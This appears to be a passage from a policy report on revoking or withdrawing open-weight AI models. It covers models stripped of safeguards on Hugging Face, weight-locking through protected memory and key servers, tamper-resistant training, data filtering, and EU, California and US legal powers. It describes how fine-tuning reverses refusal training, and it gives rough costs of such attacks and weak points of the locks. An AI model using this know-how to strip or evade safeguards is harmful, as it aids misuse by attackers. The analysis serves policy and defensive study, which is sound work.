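The modified GLM-5.3 was one of thousands of similar models. Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards, and that many were still there in November. Some were openly advertised for offensive hacking. The makers of one GLM-5.3 derivative claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware.

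Hugging Face's rules allow many of these models. They prohibit models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code, and a model without safeguards isn't necessarily designed for any of that. It may just answer every question, including harmless ones that the original model refused. But that doesn't explain why models advertised for attacks stayed up after the company had removed one, apparently for being advertised that way.

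The number of models doesn't fully explain it either. One reviewer spending half an hour on each of the 6,500 models would need 3,250 hours, or a little under two years. 10a Labs counted up to about 1,000 relevant uploads a month in early 2026, which would keep roughly three more reviewers busy. A large company could afford this. Deciding which models to remove is probably harder than finding the staff. Uploaders could also respond to stricter reviews by writing blander descriptions.

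Hugging Face's enforcement was inconsistent in other areas too. In 2023 it removed a model that imitated the Chinese leader Xi Jinping's singing voice. Its staff cited a ban on political activities in the license of the software behind the model. But the company hosted models that did essentially the same for US President Joe Biden, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*. Gorwa and Veale point out that imitating Xi's singing could be legitimate satire, and that a platform that enforces any license term an uploader chooses will have to interpret many vague ones.

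In July 2026, the European nonprofit AI Forensics found that Hugging Face was hosting tools for making sexual deepfakes, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. In 2019, GitHub removed copies of a similar tool, DeepNude, which made fake nude images of women, but several imitations were available there four years later.

### The defenders' case for hosting these models

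Security specialists often need a model to do things that look like an attack, such as explaining a piece of malware, reconstructing an intruder's steps or testing whether an exploit works on their own network. A model that refuses these requests can leave them worse equipped than the attacker, who has no reason to use a model with safeguards.

In July 2026, Hugging Face had to fall back on GLM-5.2 to investigate its own breach. Fortune (2026) reports that the attacker was an autonomous AI system that carried out "tens of thousands of automated actions". In *Be Ready Before the Attack*, Boudier (2026) advises other security teams to set up an open model on their own hardware in advance, because they can't be sure a commercial service will accept real attack data in an emergency.

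The episode is good evidence for letting people download capable models with looser limits. It is weaker evidence for hosting versions advertised for ransomware, since Z.ai's original release of GLM-5.2 was enough for Hugging Face. Defenders who need a model that refuses less might also accept an identity check before downloading, which would deter some criminals.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who makes a tool for removing models' safeguards, argues that a model without them is only "an answering machine" and that people shouldn't assume bad intentions. 10a Labs examined 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended such models, and classed 25% as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, meaning they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. An AI model did the sorting, and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgments, so the exact share is uncertain.

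Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he worries that a ready-made version on a popular site saves less capable attackers the effort.

GitHub faced a similar choice over ordinary hacking tools. In 2021 it removed code showing how to exploit flaws in Microsoft's email software, which several hacking groups were already attacking. Security researchers protested because they regularly publish such code once a fix is available. GitHub first proposed to remove malware tools that supported ongoing attacks, but after consulting its users it adopted a narrower rule against using its servers to deliver malware in active attacks.

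Hugging Face could adopt a similar rule and act only when someone uses its servers in an attack. That would protect researchers, but it would miss most misuse of downloaded models, which happens outside its servers. The comparison with exploit code is also imperfect, because a published exploit becomes less useful as people install the fix, while a model that is good at finding flaws can keep finding new ones.

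## Can downloaded weights be locked so that access can later be ended?

A developer can lock weights so that a customer's copy stops working when permission ends, but it has to build in the lock before it ships the weights. Google already offers a version of Gemini that runs on customers' own machines and shuts down after half an hour without contact. Such locks suit businesses that are willing to use approved hardware, but they fail if a single unencrypted copy gets out. A developer that wants to publish weights for everyone can't recall them, so it needs to limit what they can do before release.

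### From software escrow to weight escrow

Software companies have long used escrow for almost the opposite purpose, to protect customers who depend on a program from losing it. The supplier deposits the program's source code with a neutral company, the escrow agent. If the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the program, the agent gives the code to the customer, who can then keep the program running.

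In weight escrow, a third party would hold the weights, or the keys that unlock them, and follow agreed rules on access. The rules could require the third party to stop supplying keys once independent evaluators had confirmed a serious danger. This would stop the model from running even while its supplier was still in business, unlike ordinary escrow, which keeps a customer's software running if the supplier fails.

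A weight escrow agent would also have a much harder job than an ordinary escrow agent, which can leave a deposit untouched for years. The weight escrow agent might have to renew every customer's key daily, and any failure on its side would interrupt service for all of them. It would also need a rule for deciding when a model is too dangerous, which is harder to establish than bankruptcy. Anthropic and the US government, for example, couldn't agree on how serious the Fable 5 jailbreak was.

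The main reason to involve a third party is that customers may not trust the developer with the off switch. Suppose the developer, a representative of the customers and a safety institute each hold one share of the key, and any two shares are enough to renew access. The developer can't cut anyone off alone, but it can if the institute also withholds its share. If the developer goes bankrupt, the other two can keep renewing access, so this arrangement would also serve as ordinary escrow. Cryptographers have known how to split a key this way since the 1970s. In the commercial systems described below, however, the developer or a cloud company keeps control.

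### How a key-release system works

The technical basis is protected memory, a part of a computer that the rest of the machine can't read, including its operating system and the person who administers it. Engineers call this a trusted execution environment or an enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) gives a reference design for running a model there without revealing its weights to the owner of the machine. In outline, it works like this:

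1. The developer encrypts the weights and ships the file. Anyone can copy the file, but nobody can run it without the key.
2. The customer's machine loads a small program into protected memory. The program contains no secrets, because a customer could extract them by taking it apart.
3. The hardware computes a digital fingerprint of the program and of the software that started the machine, and signs the result with a key of its own. This signed statement is the basis of remote attestation, the check that a distant computer is running approved software on approved hardware.
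4. The program sends the statement to a key server, along with a temporary public key that it has just created.
5. The server checks the signature and the fingerprint. If both are right, it encrypts the key to the weights so that only this program can read it, and sends it back.
6. The program decrypts the weights inside protected memory and starts answering requests.

To make the model revocable, the developer adds a time limit. The program must repeat the check before the limit runs out. If the developer has revoked the customer's access, the server rejects the request and the model stops.

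Withholding the key doesn't stop a program that has already decrypted the weights, so the program must be written to stop and erase them when access expires. Remote attestation lets the developer check that the customer hasn't substituted a version without that instruction. The program also needs a clock that the customer can't turn back.

*Offline Model Guard* (2020) describes a simple form of this for mobile devices. When a license expires, the vendor stops sending the key, and the device can no longer decrypt the model stored on it. The key depends on a random number, which prevents a user from going back to an older stored copy of the model.

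### Revocation with a 24-hour key

Suppose a developer issues keys that last 24 hours, and each customer's machine renews its key when it expires. The developer discovers a danger and stops all renewals at 9 am on Wednesday. A hospital that renewed at 8 am that day can use the model until 8 am on Thursday, while one that renewed at 10 am on Tuesday loses access an hour after the cutoff. If renewals are spread evenly over the day, customers keep the model for another 12 hours on average and 24 hours at most.

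That is slower than the Fable 5 shutdown but much faster than the 30 days in the gait-analysis example. It also works even if the customer ignores the developer's messages.

Suppose a storm cuts off a hospital's internet connection for three days. The hospital loses the model when its key expires, which could be five minutes or 24 hours into the outage, even though there is no reason to revoke its access. The developer can guard against an early cutoff by having machines renew their keys every hour while keeping each key valid for 24 hours. The hospital then has at least 23 hours of service after the connection fails, but every customer can also keep using the model for at least 23 hours after a revocation.

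This trade-off is unavoidable because a machine that gets no reply can't detect whether a storm cut the connection or the customer unplugged the network cable. A 30-day key would let a research ship use the model for a month at sea, but it would also let a customer defy a recall for up to a month.

Developers can cut off cooperative customers before the key expires by sending a signed order that makes the program stop at once. Most connected machines would shut down within minutes. Only customers who are offline or who deliberately block the order would keep the model until the key expires, so the developer can choose the key's lifetime with those two groups in mind.

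### Closed models on customers' premises

Google sells something close to this design. Banks, hospitals and governments often can't send sensitive data to an outside company, so Google offers Gemini on machines in their own buildings. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in August that the platform supported protected computing on both ordinary processors and graphics chips, which large models mainly run on.

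The version for connected sites requires a particular Dell server with eight Nvidia graphics chips, and a Google technician visits to install the software. The machine needs a constant internet connection for remote attestation. If it loses contact with Google for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the virtual machines that hold the model shut down until contact resumes. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* says the purpose is to protect the weights and customers' prompts, but Google could presumably also end a customer's access by refusing the attestation.

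Google lets the cloud company Cirrascale offer Gemini on a server that can be fully air-gapped, or cut off from outside networks. Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, told VentureBeat in *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) that the weights exist only in volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. He said that if someone tampers with the protections, the machine turns itself off, records the violation and has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google.

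These protections are meant to prevent theft. They don't give Google a way to reach an air-gapped server that is working normally and whose owner wants to keep using it. According to Driggers, customers get a new version of Gemini by connecting briefly over a private line or by swapping the whole server. If Google found a danger in the old version, it might have to wait for the next connection or swap, unless the software had a built-in expiry date.

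On December 2, 2026, Anthropic's Claude models also became available in customers' own data centers through Amazon's AI Factories service. Customers provide the space and power, while AWS installs and operates the equipment, according to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026). OpenAI's models are coming to the same service, according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026). Because AWS runs the machines, the developer depends less on a lock on the weights.

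This arrangement gives customers privacy but little independence. The German trade site KIberblick, in *Claude on-premises* (2026), points out that the customer has no say if a provider switches off a model or a government bans its export. Access to the Fable models already depends on the country. KIberblick advises organizations that need to keep working if this happens to use open models. That is good advice for them, but it also shows the limits of locking, because the customers who most want protection from revocation will choose weights that nobody can revoke.

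In all these cases, a company has moved a closed model into a customer's building, and none involves locking an open-weight model. Casper and colleagues don't count locked models as open-weight in the usual sense, because users can't run the full model independently. Outside researchers also can't freely inspect or modify locked weights, because they can't read them.

### Expiring and metered models

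A developer can set a limit on a model's use in advance. *GuaranTEE* (2024) describes a system in which the developer sets either an end date or a maximum number of answers, and the program in protected memory shuts itself down when it reaches the limit. An expiry date would suit an air-gapped server because enforcing it requires no contact with the developer. But the developer would have to choose the date before knowing whether anything was wrong. If the developer found a danger two months into a twelve-month license, the model would keep running for another ten months.

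A cap on answers has the same weakness, but it runs out sooner if the customer uses the model heavily. A customer with a million answers left might use them up in a day or save them for years. So a cap limits the total harm one copy can do more reliably than it limits when the harm ends.

A stricter approach requires the owner's permission for every request. *OML*, short for open-access, monetizable and loyal, describes how this might work for a model that people can download freely (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024). The work comes largely from the Sentient Foundation, which wants developers to earn money from openly distributed models and control their use. Before each request, the user sends the owner a coded version of the question. If the owner approves, it returns a token that works only for that question. The model answers normally with a valid token and poorly without one. To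 revoke access, the owner would stop issuing tokens.

The difficulty is that users hold the whole file. If the developer just wraps the model in a program that checks for a token, a user can delete the check and run what remains. Cheng and colleagues therefore want the check to be so entangled with the model's calculations that removing it would cost as much as training the model again. They compare several ways to approach this:

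| Method | Extra computing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the check in scrambled code | Almost none | No proof of security; a skilled attacker may find the check |
| Run the model in protected memory | Moderate | Relies on the chip maker |
| Calculate on encrypted data | Often 1,000 to 100,000 times as much | Too slow for full-size language models |
| Add fingerprints (OML 1.0) | Almost none | Detects unauthorized use afterwards but doesn't prevent it |

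The third method, called homomorphic encryption, is the most attractive in theory. The user's computer does all the computation without decrypting the weights or the answer, and only the owner can decrypt the answer. But an answer that normally takes one second would take about 17 minutes at a thousandfold slowdown, and about 28 hours at a hundred-thousandfold slowdown. Casper and colleagues report that existing systems can handle models with tens of millions of weights, but Meta's Muse Glimmer has 30 billion.

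Cheng and colleagues also prove that no version of OML can be perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited permitted requests. The attacker can collect the permitted answers and train a copy on them. They calculate that a number of answers proportional to

(*d* + log(1/*δ*)) ÷ *ε*²

is enough, where *d* measures the complexity of the model, *ε* is the error the attacker will accept, and *δ* is the chance that the attempt fails. Halving the acceptable error roughly quadruples this number. The owner must therefore ration permissions, which is awkward if an honest customer needs a great many answers. The formula also describes what is sufficient, so an attacker may need far fewer.

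OML 1.0, the version of OML that Cheng and colleagues actually built, detects unreported use of a model but doesn't lock the weights. It trains the model to give secret responses to secret questions. A company that wants to host the model signs a license, puts down a deposit and reports every use. Inspectors then send the secret questions through the company's public service. If the model gives the secret response and the company hasn't reported the request, the company loses money from its deposit.

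If a host hides a share *α* of its requests, *n* independent test questions will detect this with probability 1 − (1 − *α*)^*n*. For a host that hides 10%, 30 questions give about a 96% chance of detection. In experiments on a model with about 7 billion weights, Cheng and colleagues could add roughly 1,000 fingerprints with almost no loss of accuracy. With up to 2,000 fingerprints, at least about half survived ordinary fine-tuning.

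This could help a developer find commercial hosts that kept serving a withdrawn model. It would give the developer a reason to keep the hosts' deposits, but somebody would still have to make the hosts stop. The inspectors would also miss anyone who ran the model without offering it to the public.

Another proposal, *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025), uses a small set of a model's most influential weights as an access key, so the model performs properly only when a user supplies them. The developer can update the model by changing only those weights. But a user who can copy the key can use that version of the model indefinitely. The paper appears to leave revocation to future work.

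### What the lock depends on

A key-release system works only if the chip maker keeps its signing keys secret, since anyone who had them could forge an attestation. The program that handles the weights must also not leak them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want everyone involved to be able to read that program's source code and rebuild it themselves, to check that the program in use matches the code.

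The key server is another weak point, and the best place to put it depends on what the developer fears most. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three locations:

- In the developer's account with the cloud company, it is easy to set up. But someone who took over that account could give themselves permission to decrypt the weights.
- On the developer's own machine, it avoids that risk but is harder to build and connect safely.
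- Inside protected memory alongside the model, it never has to send the key anywhere. They note that the strictest security levels, which the research organization RAND proposed for dangerous models, effectively require this.

The last option protects best against theft, but it makes revocation harder. If the key server is in the customer's building, the developer can't end access by turning off one of its own servers. It would need to program the customer's server to require regular approval from outside.

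The key server's availability creates a similar conflict. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the server for a particularly risky model offline except when a machine needs to decrypt the weights. That gives thieves less opportunity, but it is hard to do when hundreds of customers renew their keys every day.

Physical access is probably the biggest concern for a model on a customer's premises, because the customer can open the machine and study it for as long as it likes. In 2025, several academic teams used inexpensive equipment to extract secrets from Intel's and AMD's protected memory on machines they could physically reach. Chip makers can respond with better designs, but developers still have to replace or restrict the older machines. A lock that is good enough for a bank with a contract and a reputation to protect may not stop a hostile intelligence service.

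The system also offers little protection once anyone obtains an unencrypted copy of the weights. That copy could come from the developer as well as from a customer, because the weights usually exist unencrypted when training ends. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that insecure backups can defeat the protection. A developer could destroy its unencrypted copies or train the model in protected memory from the start. But most developers will want to keep a usable copy for research and repairs, and they will have to guard it for as long as the model is dangerous.

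*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford and Saravanan, 2024) describes methods meant to make even a leaked copy of a model less useful. One ties the model to features of a particular chip, such as how long it takes to do arithmetic. Another makes the model fail when someone compresses it to run on cheaper hardware. These methods aim only to make unauthorized use inconvenient, so someone with enough skill and time could still adapt the model. That might protect a company's commercial advantage for a while, but it is a weak defense if the model can help someone make a weapon, because only one person needs to get around it.

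### Making safeguards harder to remove

These locks are little use to a developer that wants anyone to be able to download, study and modify its model. Such a developer can only try to release a model that is less dangerous and stays so after others modify it.

Late in training, most models learn to refuse harmful requests. Developers can go further with "unlearning", which tries to remove the knowledge needed to answer them. But fine-tuning can undo both. Casper and colleagues report that attackers have consistently reversed leading methods within dozens of training steps. Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 without its safeguards suggest recent models still have this problem.

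Tamper-resistant training tries to make a model's dangerous abilities harder to restore by fine-tuning. In one common design, the developer fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on harmful material and measures how much of the dangerous ability comes back. The developer then adjusts the original so that the same fine-tuning restores less, and repeats the process many times.

The model may learn to withstand only the kinds of attacks the developer used in training. Casper and colleagues say that existing methods of this kind each train against a narrow class of attacks, and that defenses that look strong against some attacks can fail against others. They suggest training against a wider variety of attacks, or applying the methods for longer and earlier in training. They also accept that there may be a fundamental limit to how thoroughly a developer can suppress knowledge the model has already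 learned.

Inventors of these defenses often report that their methods resist fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, while the best defense in outside tests has lasted several hundred steps. These figures are closer than they look because each step usually processes several examples. At 32 examples a step, 300 steps would use 9,600 examples. Outside tests are still the better guide, since a real attacker won't choose settings that suit the defense. Defenses that survive several rounds of fine-tuning tend to make the model noticeably worse at general knowledge and fluent writing.

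### Filtering the training data

A developer can also keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the beginning. The UK AI Security Institute, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford tested this in the 2025 study *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and removed text related to biological threats from the training data of some of them. A simple filter first flagged documents that contained suspicious terms, and a small AI model then judged the flagged documents more carefully.

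According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, but it also discarded many harmless documents. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of text about biological threats. The UK AI Security Institute says filtering is over ten times more effective against such attacks than defenses added after training, and doesn't significantly reduce performance elsewhere. It reports that Anthropic's work on filtering also reduced harmful abilities while keeping useful ones.

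These are the best results so far, but an attack of 10,000 steps isn't expensive. By a standard rule of thumb, fine-tuning takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, or roughly 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations here. One high-end graphics chip running at 40% of its theoretical speed could do that in around nine hours, for perhaps $30 in rental fees. A larger model would cost proportionately more to fine-tune, but not enough to stop a well-funded group.

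If filtering offers lasting protection, it is probably because the attacker has to find good training material. A model that never learned a subject has to be taught it, which takes more than a few examples of the desired behavior. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle this is. It should be a larger one where the knowledge is rare or secret than where somebody can collect it from public papers.

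OpenAI's researchers found one version of data filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. Filtering attempts are hard to compare because developers seldom disclose how much data they removed. Casper and colleagues think filtering works best when it removes an entire area of science or engineering, and that it is less effective for narrower scientific topics or general tendencies such as producing toxic text.

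Cybersecurity may be the hardest area to filter, because much of what helps an attacker find a flaw also helps a programmer fix it. Z.ai could hardly have removed everything about software vulnerabilities from GLM-5.3's training and still sold it as a coding model. Filtered models can still use information from a textbook that a user supplies. An unlearning method helped prevent this in the *Deep Ignorance* study, but fine-tuning could remove the protection.

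Filtering also has to happen before training. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability at the end of a training run may have to train the model again from scratch, and filtering can't change copies that people have already downloaded. For those cases, the UK AI Security Institute suggests offering a safer replacement, so that the dangerous version goes out of date sooner. That may work well for ordinary users, who want the better model anyway.

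### Testing the worst case before release

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to make the model as capable as possible in two dangerous areas, to estimate what others might achieve by modifying it. It trained one version on biology tasks with access to a web browser, and another on hacking competition challenges. It then compared these versions with other companies' open-weight models and with OpenAI's o3, a leading closed model.

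gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below o3 on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting, according to Zhang. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 performed about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate of human expert performance. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss could add somewhat to the biological abilities available in open-weight models but would not advance them substantially, and it published the weights.

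OpenAI's method is much more informative than testing the model only as users first receive it, and it goes further than DeepSeek's tests without guardrails. But OpenAI hosted o3 and kept control of it, so showing that gpt-oss is slightly weaker than o3 doesn't show that gpt-oss is safe to publish. The comparison with existing open-weight models is more relevant, provided that those models are as dangerous after similar modification.

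The result also depends on how strong the attack was. OpenAI has skilled researchers and plenty of computing power, so its attack was probably stronger than what most people who would misuse the model could manage in its first months. But the weights will still be available when attackers have better training methods and search tools, and newer models to learn from. Most tests of tamper resistance concentrate on fine-tuning, but Casper and colleagues note that merging models, compressing them or removing parts can also weaken safeguards. A developer can repeat the tests after release as new methods appear. If the results get worse, it can stop distributing the model and warn people, but it can't add a lock to copies already downloaded.

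## Can governments order a model withdrawn?

Governments can order a developer to withdraw a model, and both the EU and the US have powers they could use to do so. An order can compel a reluctant developer to act, and a law can bind platforms and users who never accepted a license. But officials have no more technical access to downloaded copies than the developer has, so their powers work best on hosted models and unpublished weights. Many of the relevant laws also have another purpose, such as labeling fake images or protecting consumers' data.

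### The EU's power to request a withdrawal

On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act against providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a provider restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it.

The Commission can request a model's withdrawal "where necessary and appropriate", which is a vague condition. It can request mitigation measures, such as better safeguards, only if an evaluation has also raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, roughly a risk from the most capable models that could cause widespread harm. Oddly, the article doesn't attach this second condition to withdrawal, the harsher measure. A court would still expect the Commission to justify a withdrawal request, because EU law requires its measures to be proportionate.

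A typical case would probably go like this:

1. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, evaluates the model. RGPD's copy of *Article 92* allows this when the provider's documents don't settle whether it has complied, or when the office is investigating a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.
2. The office opens a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make its commitments binding and close the matter.
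3. If talks fail, the Commission requests a withdrawal or recall.
4. If the provider doesn't comply, the Commission sends it preliminary findings, hears its reply and may then fine it.

A provider that refuses a request to withdraw a model can be fined under Article 101 of the EU AI Act. The maximum is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is higher for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The EU Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

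In an emergency, the Commission could move faster. Article 93 makes the dialogue optional and doesn't expressly require an evaluation before a withdrawal request, so a willing provider could receive a request and comply the same day. An unwilling provider could delay for much longer. The draft procedural rules gave providers at least 14 days to answer preliminary findings, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. At the rate people were downloading gpt-oss-120b, 14 days would add about 1.4 million downloads.

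The draft also let the Commission reopen a closed case if earlier measures had failed or the model's systemic risks had changed significantly. This power would help if a danger appeared only after people modified the weights. The final rules, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces as *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, entered into force on August 10. The Commission doesn't seem to have requested a withdrawal or recall yet.

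### Recalling an open-weight model in the EU

The EU's power covers open-weight models. The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose model by what it can do, "regardless of the way" a provider puts it on the market. Giving a model away counts as supplying it if done in the course of a commercial activity. Meta and Z.ai would have trouble arguing that their free models are unrelated to their businesses, though a hobbyist who uploads a personal project might succeed. The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from some paperwork, but not if the model poses a systemic risk.

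If the Commission requested a withdrawal, the provider would have to take down its own download pages and stop supplying the model. The requirements of a recall are less clear, because Article 93 applies the word to models but the Act defines it only for AI systems. The Commission could presumably ask for anything the provider was able to do, such as issuing a public warning, notifying platforms and commercial hosts, and asking known users to delete their copies. A provider that did all this would probably avoid a fine even if thousands of copies kept running, because the Commission can impose one only if it finds that the provider failed intentionally or negligently.

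Article 93 also applies only to providers, not to platforms that merely host someone else's weights or people who have downloaded them. If Z.ai withdrew GLM-5.3 at the Commission's request, the request itself would not oblige Hugging Face to remove other people's copies. Z.ai might also ignore the request. The Commission could fine it, but would struggle to collect the money from a company with few assets in Europe.

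### California's 96-hour rule

California went further than the EU in one respect, by requiring developers to revoke licenses. The California Legislature's *AI Transparency Act* (2024) gave a large provider 96 hours to revoke the license of anyone it knew had disabled the hidden labels on AI-generated images, video or audio. If the licensee kept using the system afterward, government lawyers could seek a court order.

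The trigger is a failure to label, regardless of how dangerous the model's capabilities are. A harmless image generator without labels would meet it, but a text model that explained how to make nerve gas would not, because the labeling duty doesn't cover text. *SB 1000* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the law's targets as fake sexual images, scams and political disinformation.

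The 96-hour rule took effect on August 2, 2026. On September 30, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1000, which replaced it immediately.

An earlier draft of SB 1000 kept mandatory termination and shortened the deadline to 72 hours. GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model company Black Forest Labs objected that developers can't terminate open-source licenses that are meant to be perpetual and irrevocable. They wanted the law to let developers comply by telling users about good practice.

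Kühn (2026), in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, rejected this objection on behalf of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports free software. Kühn argued that the MIT license lets distributors add their own terms, so a developer could add the one California wanted. A user's rights under the GPL already end if they break its terms, and the GPL bars people from distributing software if they can't comply with both the license and their other legal obligations. Kühn also pointed out that the AI systems in wide use aren't free software.

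Kühn's argument about extra terms works for a developer planning a new release. It doesn't help with models already published under an irrevocable license, such as Gemma 4. The final version of SB 1000 avoids the problem by letting the provider send a notice instead of terminating, as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains:

| | Original Act | June 2026 draft | SB 1000 as enacted |
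|---|---|---|---|
| Which providers it covers | Those with over 1 million monthly visitors or users | Any whose system is publicly accessible in California | Any whose system is publicly accessible in California |
| What a provider must do when it knows of the change | Revoke the license within 96 hours | Terminate permission within 72 hours | Terminate permission or notify the licensee within 72 hours |
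| What the licensee must do | Stop using the system after revocation | Stop using or sharing the system, including copies and modified versions, after termination | Fix the system or stop using and sharing it within 96 hours of a notice, and report back |

If the licensee doesn't report back, or reports that it has done neither, the provider must inform the state's attorney general. If the provider takes the full 72 hours to send a notice and the licensee takes the full 96 hours to respond, ending the violation will take exactly a week.

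The new rule could require a company to stop using a modified model even though its irrevocable Apache 2.0 license remained in force. Legislators could write a similar rule that applies when a model has a dangerous ability. If Meta then sent a notice to the hospital running a version of Llama 4 that gives lethal drug advice, the hospital would have a legal duty to respond.

But the rule applies only to licensees the provider can identify, and providers don't have to monitor anyone. The Build's *SB 1000 Everyone Is a Covered Provider Now*, a programmer's commentary on the August draft, concluded that a developer who publishes weights under a permissive license has practically nobody whose license it can terminate. The notice option makes the rule easier to follow, but anonymous downloaders still won't get a notice.

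### A takedown duty for hosting platforms

From January 1, 2027, California will also regulate the platforms. Websites that offer model weights or source code for download must not knowingly make available a generative AI system that fails to add the required labels. This rule covers Hugging Face and GitHub, and could also cover a university's download page because it applies to sites of any size. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, whereas platforms can apply their own rules as they see fit.

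SB 1000 greatly broadens the duty by removing the million-user threshold for providers. The Build warned that checking each model would take too much work, so platforms would use automatic filters, block Californian visitors or require uploaders to vouch for their models.

It isn't clear how the developer of an open-weight image generator could comply with SB 1000, which requires labels that are permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. A person who has the weights can often delete the labeling step in an afternoon. The law requires only what is technically feasible. A court could decide that this limit excuses developers of open-weight models from providing durable labels, or that they can't lawfully offer such models in California.

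The word "knowingly" gives platforms some protection, but it also gives them a reason not to test uploads, because a platform that tests every upload will learn about violations and have to act on them. A better version of this rule for dangerous models would have a public body test the models and send platforms a list of those to remove. Platforms could then search for re-uploads without having to judge the danger themselves.

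### Export controls and hosted models

The US government had no equivalent of Article 93 when it acted against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, so it used export controls. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identified the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. That law lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a license for an activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The department has often used these notices, called "is-informed" letters, to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China.

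The June order applied to all foreigners, but it seems to have taken the same form. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes it as a notice that Anthropic needed an export license for the two models.

These letters are fast because the department can send one to a single company without consulting the public or explaining itself. They are also hard to challenge, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the law normally used to contest federal agency decisions in court, although constitutional claims remain possible. By contrast, the Court of Justice can review all of the Commission's decisions under the EU AI Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*.

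Anthropic might have had a good case against the order anyway. Its foreign customers received the model's answers, not its weights, so it is doubtful that Anthropic exported the model to them. It is also unclear how a jailbreak for finding software flaws related to weapons of mass destruction. But Anthropic complied, and the department withdrew the order before any court ruled on it.

Export controls are a clumsy way to withdraw a dangerous model because they leave Americans free to use it. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, it could have kept serving Americans, including any who wanted to misuse the model.

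### The exemption for published technology

Export controls are far weaker once a developer has published the weights. US rules generally don't apply to technology or software that the public can obtain and is free to share. Google therefore doesn't need an export license each time someone abroad downloads Gemma 4. But a file that forty laboratories received in confidence doesn't count as published, so the government could still restrict its export.

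The Biden administration kept this distinction in January 2025, when it introduced a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticizes the rule for excluding models with public weights, which left most open AI development uncovered. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

The Commerce Department could narrow the exemption, as it did in 2020 for files that machines can use to make guns. The history of those files suggests that an order issued after release achieves little. In May 2013, the State Department told Defense Distributed, a Texas group, to take down its plans for a 3D-printed plastic pistol. The group removed the files from its own page, but people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days, and copies stayed on file-sharing sites. The group then spent years in court over whether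 the government could restrict the files.

The constitutional question could come up for model weights as well. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code because programmers use code to exchange ideas. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections. People don't read weights or write them by hand, which makes it harder to argue that weights are speech or that copyright covers them. If courts accepted this reasoning, developers would have a weaker claim to own their weights and a weaker defense against an order not to publish them.

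### Where export controls can still reach open-weight models

Khawam argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints. The most obvious is before publication, when only the developer and perhaps a few partners have the file. Another is computing power, because restricting chip sales can keep some buyers from running a very large model at scale, even if they have the weights. Chip restrictions don't stop people from running a small model on a laptop. The government can also forbid Americans to help foreign weapons programs, and that ban can apply even when the technology they use is public.

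None of these measures can recall a model. They can delay its release or make it harder for some people to run, which may be worth doing for the largest and most dangerous models. They would have to cover suppliers in other countries too, because buyers who can't get American chips could otherwise rent chips elsewhere.

US export controls don't stop a Chinese company from publishing weights in China. In September 2026, Lawfare described a debate in Washington over making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Liability for hosts could quickly remove Chinese models from American clouds and platforms, but private copies would keep working. It would also remove useful models such as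 GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used to investigate its own breach.

Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* links officials' proposed restrictions to allegations that Chinese companies had distilled American models. A ban based on a model's country of origin would cover harmless Chinese models but not dangerous American ones. The article opposes a ban but argues that developers of open models, like other developers, should have to reduce foreseeable risks.

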